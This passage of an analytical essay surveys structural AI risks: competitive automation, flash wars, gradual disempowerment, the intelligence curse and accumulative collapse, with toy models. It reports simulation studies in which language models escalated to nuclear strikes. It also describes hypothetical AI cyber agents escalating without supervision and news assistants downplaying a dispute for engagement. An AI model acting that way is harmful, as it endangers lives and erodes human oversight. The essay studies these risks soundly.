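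The fine works only if the regulator enforces it. If inspectors catch half of the firms that drop their check-ins, the fine has to exceed 2 for the expected penalty to exceed 1. The fine also has to cover both firms. If only A's country imposes it, A keeps its check-ins and earns 1 while B drops them and earns 4. A's government then has a reason to abolish the fine, as the stricter countries do in version 1c of the production web.

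Two firms that expect to compete for many years might keep their check-ins without a regulator. Suppose each keeps its check-ins as long as the other does, and drops them for good if the other ever drops them. Cheating raises a firm's profit by 1 in the first year and lowers it by 1 in every later year. If a firm values next year's profit at a fraction $\delta$ of this year's, the later losses add up to $\delta/(1-\delta)$. This is at least 1 when $\delta$ is at least one half, so a reasonably patient firm has no reason to cheat. But each firm has to be able to see what the other does, and a newcomer that never had check-ins can upset the arrangement.

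The result also depends on the payoffs. If check-ins prevented enough expensive mistakes, firms would keep them out of self-interest and there would be no dilemma. Society would fare worse if both firms earned 3.5 when both dropped their check-ins. They would then prefer a world without check-ins and lobby against the fine. The fine would have to exceed 2.5 to make keeping check-ins the better choice whatever the rival does. The production web is closer to this second case, because its owners get richer for a long time and much of the harm falls on other people.

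### Flash wars

Critch also tells a story in which the rivals are states and the disaster happens much faster. Two countries each build AI systems to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In version 1a, each system automatically retaliates with everything the country has if it detects an attack. A system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In version 1b, people watch the screens, but their governments have publicly instructed them to retaliate in the same way if the system reports an attack. The system gives a false alarm, the staff follow their instructions, and the war kills everyone.

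A more reliable detector would make both versions less likely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each country's system has a 1 per cent chance each year of a false alarm convincing enough to trigger retaliation. Over 30 years, the chance that at least one of the two systems produces such an alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 45\%.$$

Halving the error rate cuts the 45 per cent figure to about 26 per cent. Keeping the original detectors but employing staff who recognise nine out of ten false alarms and are allowed to refuse to retaliate cuts it to about 6 per cent. The staff in version 1b are not allowed to refuse, so the figure stays at 45 per cent.

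The false alarm sets off the war, but it would be harmless if the two countries had not threatened to annihilate each other. Critch argues that the fast and slow versions of the war share the same underlying process, which is deterring major threats with major threats. A flash war can therefore be both an accident and a structural failure. A slower war leaves more time for someone to make peace, but Critch can also imagine two sides reluctantly building ever more lethal robots until both populations are gone.

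According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a pledge rules out version 1a but still allows version 1b, in which a person formally makes the decision with only the machine's report to go on. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that studies global risks, writes in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) that AI speeds up military decisions and leaves less time for human judgement, so commanders may rely on a recommendation without waiting for detailed analysis.

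A conflict could also escalate without any malfunction. *Before It's Too Late* (Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) describes a case in which one state uses an AI agent to break into computer networks and another uses an agent to defend them. The attacking agent may learn that more aggressive attacks get it further, and the defending agent may learn that striking back protects its network better than waiting. Each is pursuing the goal it was given, but unless people supervise the agents and have procedures for containing a crisis, the cyberattacks could keep escalating and have effects in the physical world.

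The SIPRI essay cites no experiment for this case, and its main precedent, the 2010 flash crash, comes from financial markets. It points out that AI companies mostly evaluate their own agents separately, and that nothing requires or enables them to test how their agents behave with a competitor's. Agents could therefore pass all of their developer's tests without those tests detecting the spiral.

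### Language models in simulated crises

To see how language models handle a confrontation, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play eight invented nations in a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five escalated at first, and their decisions followed no predictable pattern. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that escalation was less common than peaceful action, and that violent or nuclear choices were rare.

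The results that attracted the most attention come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

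Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, the simulation gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more extreme than intended. Only the side that took the action knew the escalation was an accident.

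In 95 per cent of games, at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller weapons on the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of threatening strategic strikes, which could destroy a whole country. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a large nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other.

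There are several reasons not to read the 95 per cent as a forecast:

- **The rules reward escalation.** The side that takes the more extreme action usually gains territory, and a big enough lead wins the game. Some instructions also told the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again.
- **The count may include threats.** The threshold for tactical use is 450 on Payne's scale, and a threat of strategic strikes is 850. A side that jumped straight to the threat would seem to count as having crossed the threshold for use, although it had fired nothing.
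- **The sample is small.** There were only 21 games, and developers have since released newer models. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* also pointed out that the study had not undergone peer review.

Jensen and colleagues, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI, found that models chose nuclear options far less often. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of answers involved a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and every model chose actual use in less than 2 per cent.

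The two studies' results differ partly because they count different things. Payne reports the share of games with at least one nuclear action, and an average game contains about 31 choices. If a model chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time and each choice were independent, about 47 per cent of such games would include it. A low rate per decision can therefore add up to a high risk per crisis. The benchmark also has no opponent who responds, so it can't show how one side's threat changes the other side's next move.

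The models' answers in the benchmark were unstable. Answers matched across all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 24 per cent of these questions. Models also chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, compared with about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that the difference between countries may partly reflect real differences in military doctrine, that the multiple-choice format left out options such as private signalling, and that they had no human answers for comparison.

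The language a model reasons in can change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a board game against a country without them. Launching always won the game, and the prompt mentioned neither civilians nor morality. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When the country was already winning easily, the model launched in 40 per cent of English runs. Telling it to reason in English raised this to 93 per cent, while telling it to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, gave 37 per cent. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent used a board game because several models refuse to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, which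 is another reason not to treat any of these rates as a fixed property of a model.

The simulations also bear on whether escalation is really agent-agnostic. Payne ran the same scenario, a test of an alliance's credibility with no deadline, with different pairs of models:

| Players | Highest level reached | Length of game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 (strategic nuclear threat) | 16 turns |
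| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 (above the threshold for tactical use) | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 (nuclear signalling) | 40 turns |

Two restrained players avoided a nuclear exchange under the same rules that led other pairs into one, so the identity of the agents mattered a lot. Their restraint also depended on the situation, because GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in every game with a deadline and in only 17 per cent of those without one. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other details in those scenarios.

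But restraint was also a losing strategy. In games without a deadline against other models, GPT-5.2 lost every time, while Claude, which escalated readily, won every time. If defence ministries chose advisers by their record in games like these, they would discard the restrained model and keep the aggressive one, whichever company had made it. People's selection of agents would then make the process agent-agnostic.

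An agreement between states to use only restrained models would remove that pressure, much as the fine does for the freight firms. Inspectors would need to be able to tell a restrained model from an aggressive one, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, there is currently no method for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

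## Why might institutions stop serving people they no longer need?

When a government cuts disability payments, clerks send the letters, and some of those clerks have disabled relatives. One might leak the plan to a newspaper, others might apply the new rules leniently, and a few might resign. Their resistance can make the minister back down without losing a vote. If software does the clerks' work, only voters and judges are left to object.

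Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud build on this kind of dependence in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Critch's production web shows how competition might push people out of jobs and decisions. The six authors ask what would still make institutions serve people afterwards. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
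2. People keep them in line in two ways: through deliberate acts such as voting and shopping, and because the institutions can't run without human labour and thought.
3. As an institution relies less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and its results can drift away from what people want.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that is bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
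5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and might eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

*Gradual disempowerment*, their name for this outcome, requires no hostile AI system and no single transformative advance.

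The first claim is that existing institutions have served people well on average. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that these institutions also produce wars and pollution, but argues that people have become far more numerous, richer and longer-lived under them.

### The influence people have without trying

*Explicit control* is what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting, choosing one shop over another, or taking a company to court. *Implicit alignment* is the tendency of institutions to serve people because people do the work inside them. The clerks in the disability office weren't trying to control the ministry, but the ministry could act only through them. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

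Explicit control also depends on implicit alignment, so the third claim covers both kinds of influence. A vote matters if officials count it honestly and soldiers accept the result, and a shopper's choices matter if the shopper has an income.

Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work, leave or organise. Slave plantations depended on the labour of enslaved people, yet treated them with extreme cruelty. So the second claim holds best for democracies with free labour markets, and people elsewhere may have less of this influence to lose.

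### The economy: pay and spending

In the United States, workers' pay makes up about 60 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms therefore need people both to make their products and to buy them. Since wages fund much of this spending, a large fall in wages would weaken people's influence both as workers and as customers.

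Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on firms to replace people with AI:

- **Competition.** Firms that automate take business from those that don't, as in the production web.
- **Scale.** Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, while copying a trained AI system costs only the computing power to run it.
- **Gaps in regulation.** Employers face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, and few equivalent costs apply to AI.
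- **Disinvestment in advance.** If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they spend less on training for it. People then become worse at the job compared with AI, which speeds up the replacement.

Employers already respond to the first three pressures when they consider other kinds of automation. The fourth is more speculative, but it only requires people to act on their expectations.

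Wages depend on which tasks remain for people. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) by ranking tasks according to how much computation they require. As computing improves, machines take over tasks in order, starting with those that require the least. This makes the economy more productive, which raises demand for the tasks that still need a person, but it also crowds displaced workers into fewer tasks. At first the productivity gain is larger, so wages rise. Once machines do most tasks, crowding outweighs it and wages fall, unless the economy builds new machines and factories quickly enough to keep labour scarce.

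| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks become automatable each year, and some always remain | They keep rising, along with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
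| Bout of automation | Many tasks very quickly, but some always remain | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the scenarios where some tasks always remain, the speed of automation decides the outcome. Let $a$ be the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With the parameter values from the paper's simulations, long-run wage growth $g_w$ comes to

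$$g_w = \begin{cases} 2a & \text{if } a \le 9\% \\ 2\,(18\% - a) & \text{if } 9\% < a \le 18\% \\ 0 & \text{if } a > 18\% \end{cases}$$

In the model, wages grow by 2 per cent when automation proceeds at 1 per cent a year. Faster automation is better for workers until it reaches 9 per cent a year. Above 18 per cent, machines take over tasks faster than the economy can build up capital, and wages fall to the return on an equivalent machine and stay there. These thresholds depend on the chosen parameters, but automation can either raise or lower wages.

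Kulveit and colleagues use a wage chart based on the baseline AGI scenario. The blogger Lydia Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, notes that this is one of four scenarios and assumes an upper limit on how complex human tasks can be. If there is no limit, people may always have something left to do. She also reports the economist Philip Trammell's reply that firms have a reason to automate work wherever wages stay high, so the tasks people keep for now may attract the next round of investment. Korinek and Suh also consider societies that reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even after machines could do everything.

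### Richer, with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute disempowerment*. In the relative form, people may live comfortably, even better than now, but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In the absolute form, they can no longer secure food, shelter and other basic needs.

A newer set of forecasts helps show what the relative kind might look like. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from an institute run by the AI company Anthropic, model the US economy up to 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. GDP is 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Setting GDP without AI at 100, and assuming that labour's share would otherwise have stayed at 60 per cent, the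 income splits like this:

| | Without AI | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 132 |
| Workers' share | 60 | 59 |
| Capital owners' share | 40 | 73 |

Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, but office wages end up 11.5 per cent lower and pay in jobs such as construction 34 per cent higher. Capital owners receive about 80 per cent more than they would have without AI, and they can spend the extra on property, advertising or political campaigns.

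The shift matters less if workers own much of the capital, for example through pension funds. But capital ownership is much more unequal than the ability to work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that each person has only one brain, whereas a few people can accumulate most of the capital, and ownership of AI services is even more concentrated. So by default, AI that replaces labour increases inequality.

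Absolute disempowerment takes further steps, and an extension of the model by Korinek and Suh shows one route to it. They add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Once machines can do every job, the wage $w$ compared with the rent $Q$ on a unit of this resource is

$$\frac{w}{Q} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{M}{K+L}$$

$M$ is the amount of the fixed resource, $K$ the stock of machines, $L$ the number of workers, and $\alpha$ the share of income that goes to machines and workers together. If $K+L$ grows tenfold, a day's wage rents a tenth as much land. People need land for food and housing, so those who live on wages alone could become destitute in an economy that produces more than ever. Landowners and people supported by their government would be fine. Absolute disempowerment therefore requires both the labour market and the state to fail people.

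Some forms of relative disempowerment might be pleasant. 80,000 Hours mentions a society in which benevolent AI systems manage everything well and people flourish. But people could hand over control without meaning to and have no way to take it back if the systems' management got worse.

### What the labour market shows so far

Korinek and colleagues describe the effects of AI in economy-wide labour data as relatively muted, even though AI use has grown rapidly. They say this could mean that the effects will stay small or that a much larger change is only beginning. In their model, the scenarios barely diverge before 2027, so current data isn't yet enough to tell them apart. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and they leave out robotics and politics. They surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose median answers imply that office employment will be 4 per cent lower by 2030.

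Labour's share of income might be a more sensitive indicator, but it could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a fall the surefire marker that firms are adopting AI agents. However, the investment manager PIMCO describes a long decline in the US share, in a period when manufacturing moved abroad and trade unions weakened. The case for blaming AI would be stronger if the share fell fastest in the industries that use the most AI.

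The incentives to automate are well documented, and a large fall in labour's share of income is plausible but hasn't happened. Based on historical evidence, a smaller share would probably reduce workers' influence, but the economic models don't include this link.

### Culture: ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as the beliefs, stories, habits and norms that pass from person to person. Ideas compete for attention, and the ones people repeat survive. Until recently, every idea needed human minds to carry it. This loosely limited how harmful an idea could become, since a sect that forbade its members to eat would soon die out.

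AI systems can now write texts, choose which ones people see, and discuss them with users as companions or advisers. They can also read what other AI systems write. An idea could therefore spread without benefiting the people who encounter it.

Imagine that sellers use AI agents to write product descriptions and shoppers use other agents to read them. Sellers test thousands of wordings and keep those that lead to purchases. Within months the descriptions contain phrases that work well on shopping agents but mean little to people. The shopping agents then use the same phrases to explain their choices to their owners. No person wrote or preferred this language, but people now hear it every day. This would be a nuisance in product descriptions, but it would matter much more if the same process shaped how people thought about their neighbours or their government.

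This is the least tested part of the argument. People spread ideas that harmed them long before computers existed, so the old limit was never strict, and people can still reject what a machine tells them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) makes the sweeping claim that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but cites only one work for it, from 2014. It also overstates its case in treating culture as where disempowerment begins, since a fall in wages could start the process just as well.

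*Polarization by Design* (2025) gives a more precise reason for concern, although its formal model is about people using AI to shape opinion. In the model, a ruling elite needs majority approval for its policies and doesn't know which policies it will want in future. It gains by keeping the public divided, because it can then win a majority for either side by persuading a few people. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite divides the public faster. The result is less clear with two rival elites, since each may prefer to unite voters behind its own position to keep the other from winning a majority.

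### The state: taxes, soldiers and consent

Governments depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, staff public offices, and mostly obey the law without being forced to. This gives citizens bargaining power. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and taxpayers can demand a say in how the government spends their money.

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) describes this bargain as a game between an elite and everyone else. The elite gives away just enough to make revolt not worth the trouble. No revolt happens, but the threat of one still determines how much people get. Because the threat is temporary, people can't rely on promises made under pressure, so they demand lasting arrangements such as the vote and social rights. The paper cites evidence that between 1820 and 1938 European countries tended to extend the vote when signs of a possible revolution increased.

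A simplified version shows what automated policing could change. Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability $q$. Success would give the public 60 per cent of national income, failure would give it nothing, and fighting costs the equivalent of 10 per cent either way. The elite then has to offer

$$\theta = 60q - 10$$

per cent of national income to prevent a revolt. If the chance of success is one half, it must offer 20 per cent. If surveillance and armed drones that never disobey reduce the chance to one fifth, it need offer only 2 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the direction follows from the game. von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reaches a similar view of the military, although he considers mass automation of work and rising inequality the main threats to democracy and gives cheaper repression a supporting role.

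The best real-world evidence comes from *rentier states*, which live on income from a resource such as oil and have little need to tax their people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over 8,000 dollars between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the oil money and most people remained in extreme poverty. Child deaths there fell from 263 per thousand births but were still at 109 in 2010.

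Oman's government provides public services to people it doesn't need to tax. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power, so their welfare spending depends on the threats they see to their rule. Norway is also a hopeful case, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its people share in the wealth. The cases show that governments can neglect people they don't need to tax, and that politics can prevent it. They are weaker evidence about a state that needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers, because even Equatorial Guinea's government needs guards.

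AI could push ordinary states towards this position through their budgets. Most governments raise much of their money by taxing pay. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models this for the 27 EU countries. In the model, automation always lowers labour's share of private-sector income. Rising pay in public services could in theory make up for that, but it doesn't at the values calibrated for the EU or any of its members. Governments could respond by taxing capital more or spreading its ownership, two of the options that *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines for the United States. Taxing capital would protect the budget but make the government depend on whoever owned the capital.

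### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine start from the same comparison with oil. Under the "resource curse", countries rich in natural resources tend to do worse for their ordinary citizens than countries with varied economies. In the analogous *intelligence curse*, powerful actors such as states and large companies earn their money from AI and lose their incentive to invest in people. In their account, powerful actors care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because people can threaten their hold on power. Governments build schools, for example, partly because educated workers pay more tax.

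Drago and Laine argue that even if people always want human teachers, that demand won't help if nobody has a reason to fund the schools. They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, because AI won't run out as oil does and can also replace soldiers and officials. As a sign of the curse, they suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. A government whose revenue from AI companies approached those levels would be starting to look like a rentier state.

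Drago and Laine describe the labour market more specifically than *Gradual Disempowerment* does. In *pyramid replacement*, large office-based firms first hire fewer beginners, which is easier than firing people. Later the firms lay off junior staff and then managers, often during a recession, until only the top executives remain, and perhaps not even them. Drago and Laine admit that the last stage is their most speculative and that regulation, unions and caution among managers could slow the whole process.

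If this is right, young people looking for their first office job should feel the effects first. Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting pay in occupations exposed to AI as mixed. Wages keep rising in the business-as-usual scenario of Korinek and Suh's model. The model has no default scenario, although Drago and Laine say it shows wages falling sharply by default.

The two arguments share many premises but differ on who ends up in charge:

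| | Gradual disempowerment | Intelligence curse |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps power | Some people gain at first, but in the end nobody is in control | The people who own AI, capital and resources |
| Why others lose out | The economy, culture and the state all drift once they can run without people | Powerful actors no longer profit from investing in them |
| What AI must be able to do | Replace people step by step, with no single breakthrough | Replace nearly all human labour |

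Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, holds a view close to the intelligence curse. As Qureshi summarises it in the introduction to an interview, a small group with very capable AI could make elections, laws and strikes ineffective while leaving them in place on paper. Gradual disempowerment also requires the owners themselves to lose control of what they own. Tom Davidson has questioned whether that would happen if AI systems stayed loyal to their users. 80,000 Hours gives an example of how it might. A board overrules its AI's advice, the share price collapses because the AI's strategy was better, and the next board doesn't overrule the AI. It is debatable whether the first board had lost control or had merely made a bad decision.

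### How losses in one domain weaken the others

Someone who loses a job to AI can normally turn to a union, a political party or a newspaper. Each of these defences works only if another part of society is healthy. The following hypothetical chain of events shows how they could fail one after another.

| Step | What happens | Support for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insurers, banks and law firms in a country replace most of their office staff with AI | The incentives exist, but economy-wide data show only small effects so far |
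| 2 | Income tax falls, and the government makes up for it by taxing the few companies that run the AI | Rentier states show that governments can live on a narrow source of revenue |
| 3 | Parliament debates a law requiring human review of automated decisions, and the companies threaten to move their data centres abroad | Companies already use such threats to win lower taxes |
| 4 | Most voters get their news from the same companies' assistants, which play down the dispute because users stop reading when it comes up | No direct evidence |
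| 5 | Parliament drops the law, and hospitals and courts automate next | Conjecture that depends on steps 2 to 4 |

A strike at step 1 doesn't work because the firms no longer need the strikers. Voting is less effective at step 3 because any government would need the same companies' taxes. A newspaper could still expose the threat, but at step 4 few people would hear about it. Nobody in the chain has to want people to lose influence. After step 5, the companies earn more, the government depends on them more, and the next proposal for human review is less likely to succeed. This is *reinforcing feedback*, in which a change produces effects that amplify it.

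Other effects, called *balancing feedback*, counteract this change. Until step 5, the office workers still vote, and a large group of angry, educated people who have lost their jobs has serious political influence in any democracy. Rival companies or newspapers have a reason to publicise the threat. A government could also build up public ownership of AI companies at step 2, as Norway did with its oil. The outcome depends on which effects are faster. The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as taxes on AI revenue and required human oversight, need a government that still has reason to listen to its citizens.

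Two formal models published in 2026 describe such loops. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, firms depend on workers for both labour and savings, which help pay for new machines. Automation reduces pay, so workers' savings become less useful compared with other sources of finance. If relying on these savings eventually costs more than it brings in, and the cost of moving away from them stays limited, the economy stops relying on them entirely within a finite time. The proof does not establish whether a real economy meets these conditions.

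*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a loop between the economy, politics and culture in which institutions focus on visible crises, delegate more decisions to AI, and lose the expertise they would need to take those decisions back. In the simulation, their ability to reverse this delegation falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as a right to contest automated decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. Sahoo built the loop into his equations, so the simulation shows how quickly it might run under his assumptions but isn't evidence that it exists.

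The sixth claim, that the loss would be permanent, has the least support. Many societies have recovered from oligarchy and dictatorship, but their rulers still needed workers and soldiers. Rulers in this scenario don't, so history offers little evidence for or against permanence. The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving without interruption. According to the sociological critique in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Kasirzadeh's accumulative-risk scenario makes the same assumption. If progress stalled while hospitals, armies and tax offices still needed most of their staff, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

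## Can many moderate harms add up to a collapse?

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes people losing their influence while the economy may keep growing. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a more violent route to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts two hypotheses.

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk. On the *decisive* hypothesis, it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be the decisive moment of human history. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse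 gas seems minor.

Researchers usually class the accumulating harms, such as deepfakes, surveillance and job losses, as ethical or social. If she is right, people who study those harms and people who study extinction are partly studying the same process.

### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh's main example is set in 2040, when AI assistants, agents and connected household devices run much of daily life and five groups of harm have built up. The last column of the table shows how each group could weaken the remedies for the others. Kasirzadeh states some of these links and only implies others.

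| Harm | Situation in 2040 | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Agreement on laws against the other harms |
| Insecurity | Criminals use hijacked devices to attack power grids, small laboratories design pathogens, and people can't tell genuine messages from fakes | Trust in evidence and official warnings |
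| Surveillance and lost trust | Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as authoritarian states do | Protest, because people censor themselves |
| Economic destabilisation | Nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs have gone, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of wealth | Taxes on the companies that benefit |
| Rights infringement | Opaque systems profile people unfairly | Legal challenges, because nobody is clearly accountable |

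The job losses show how some harms can make another harder to fix. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could make up for lost wages. In the scenario it falls short because of political constraints and because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. Voters could try to overcome that resistance, but propaganda has divided them and surveillance discourages them from protesting.

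The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts stop essential services, and already unstable financial markets crash. Riots follow, and years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to help restore order. AI errors that used to be minor spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

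In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025) describe the same pattern on a smaller scale. A criminal organisation takes over a city by intimidating witnesses, corrupting the police and gaining a reputation that silences opponents. Each success makes the city less able to prevent the next one. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt suspect that most existential risks would involve such a spiral, though they admit they have no tight argument for this.

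Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that humanity has survived earlier collapses of civilisations by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected. She points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that damage can spread, but gives little support to the claim that the damage would be permanent, since economies recovered. She doesn't estimate where the critical thresholds lie, and she calls for simulations to test the hypothesis.

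### A simple model of damage and recovery

A toy model makes the logic of a threshold exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it isn't Kasirzadeh's. Let $D$ be the damage to a society's institutions, from 0 (none) to 100 (nothing left that could repair them). Each year AI adds a harm $h$, and the society repairs some of the damage:

$$D_{\text{next year}} = D + h - 0.2\,D\left(1 - \frac{D}{100}\right)$$

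The last term is recovery, which is only 1.8 points a year when damage is 10, because there is little to repair and few people have noticed the damage. Recovery peaks at 5 points a year when damage reaches 50. It falls back to 1.8 when damage reaches 90, because the courts, newspapers and agencies that would do the repairs are themselves badly damaged.

If $h = 4$, damage rises from zero and settles near 28, where recovery also equals 4. If $h = 5.5$, damage never settles, because recovery can't exceed 5. The threshold is therefore a yearly harm of 5. A small increase past it eventually leads to collapse, where damage would otherwise have settled at a tolerable level.

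The collapse would be hard to see coming. With $h = 5.5$, damage reaches 39 after 20 years and 51 after 40 years. At that point it is growing by only about half a point a year, which officials could easily mistake for stability. After that, recovery weakens, and damage grows faster and reaches 100 in year 80.

Even when the yearly harm is below the threshold, a sudden shock can cause a collapse. With $h = 4$, recovery equals the yearly harm at two levels of damage, the settled level of 28 and a higher level of about 72. Starting from 28, a shock of 40 points leaves damage below 72, and it slowly falls back toward 28. A shock of 50 points pushes damage past 72, where recovery can no longer keep up, and damage reaches 100 about 16 years later. The table shows how the safety margin shrinks as the yearly harm grows.

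| Yearly harm $h$ | Damage settles at | Point of no return | Shock needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 4.2 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| 4.8 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 4.95 | 45 | 55 | 10 |

This example illustrates the accumulative hypothesis. Raising the yearly harm by half, from 3.2 to 4.8, cuts the shock needed to cause a collapse by two thirds. A blackout that one society would survive could therefore cause the collapse of another that had looked almost as healthy.

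The model puts very different harms on a single scale and keeps the yearly harm constant. Its most important assumption is that heavy damage impairs recovery. If recovery were 20 per cent of the damage each year, damage would level off at 27.5 with a yearly harm of 5.5, and there would be no point of no return. So the perfect storm depends on the claim that the harms make one another harder to remedy, and a long list of harms isn't enough to establish that claim.

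### What if people fight back?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people usually respond as harms accumulate. He objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. He also thinks they treat technology as the driver of events and leave out organised conflict, so that people become onlookers.

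This criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk allows for local recoveries, and she considers in a footnote when balancing feedback could no longer contain an escalating process. But neither idea appears in her story of 2040, so most of the criticism stands.

Jedlička proposes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. One is that people act on their interpretation of a situation, whether or not it is correct. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money. If the public blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused, people are just as angry at AI as if it had caused them.

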